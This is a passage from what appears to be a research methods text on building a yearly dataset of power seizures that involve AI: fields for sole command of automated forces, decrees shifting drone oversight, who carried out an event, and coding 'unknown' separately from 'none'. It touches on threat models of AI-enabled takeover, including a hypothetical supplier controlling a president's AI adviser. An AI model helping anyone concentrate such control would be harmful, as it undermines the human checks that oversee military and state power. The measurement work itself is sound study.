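Coders would have to fill in the AI fields for every leader every year, whether or not a seizure had occurred. If they did so only after a seizure, they might find that most of the leaders involved had sole command of automated forces, but they could not tell whether this made a seizure more likely, because sole command might be just as common among leaders who never attempted one. Four fields for about 190 countries come to about 760 entries a year, which a small team could manage if the information is public.

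A change in one of these fields should also count as an event in its own right. Suppose a president issues a decree removing the defence ministry's right to approve domestic drone operations. The decree closes no legislature and changes no term limit, so every existing list of coups and takeovers might omit it. Recording the date of the decree would let researchers later check whether such steps tend to precede seizures of power.

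Each event would also need a field for who carried it out, because that person may not be the leader. If a supplier's chief executive turned out to control the president's AI adviser, coders could record the discovery under the president's spell without listing the president as the person who seized power.

Secrecy is the biggest obstacle, because governments classify military systems and those with the most concentrated control may be the least open about it. Coders must therefore record "unknown" separately from "none", and should mark uncertain answers, as Chatterton and colleagues do. Suppose that, of 100 governments, 20 are known to let one person command automated forces, 30 are known not to, and 50 reveal nothing. The true share is between 20 and 70 percent. Dropping the unknowns would give 40 percent, which looks much more exact than the evidence allows.
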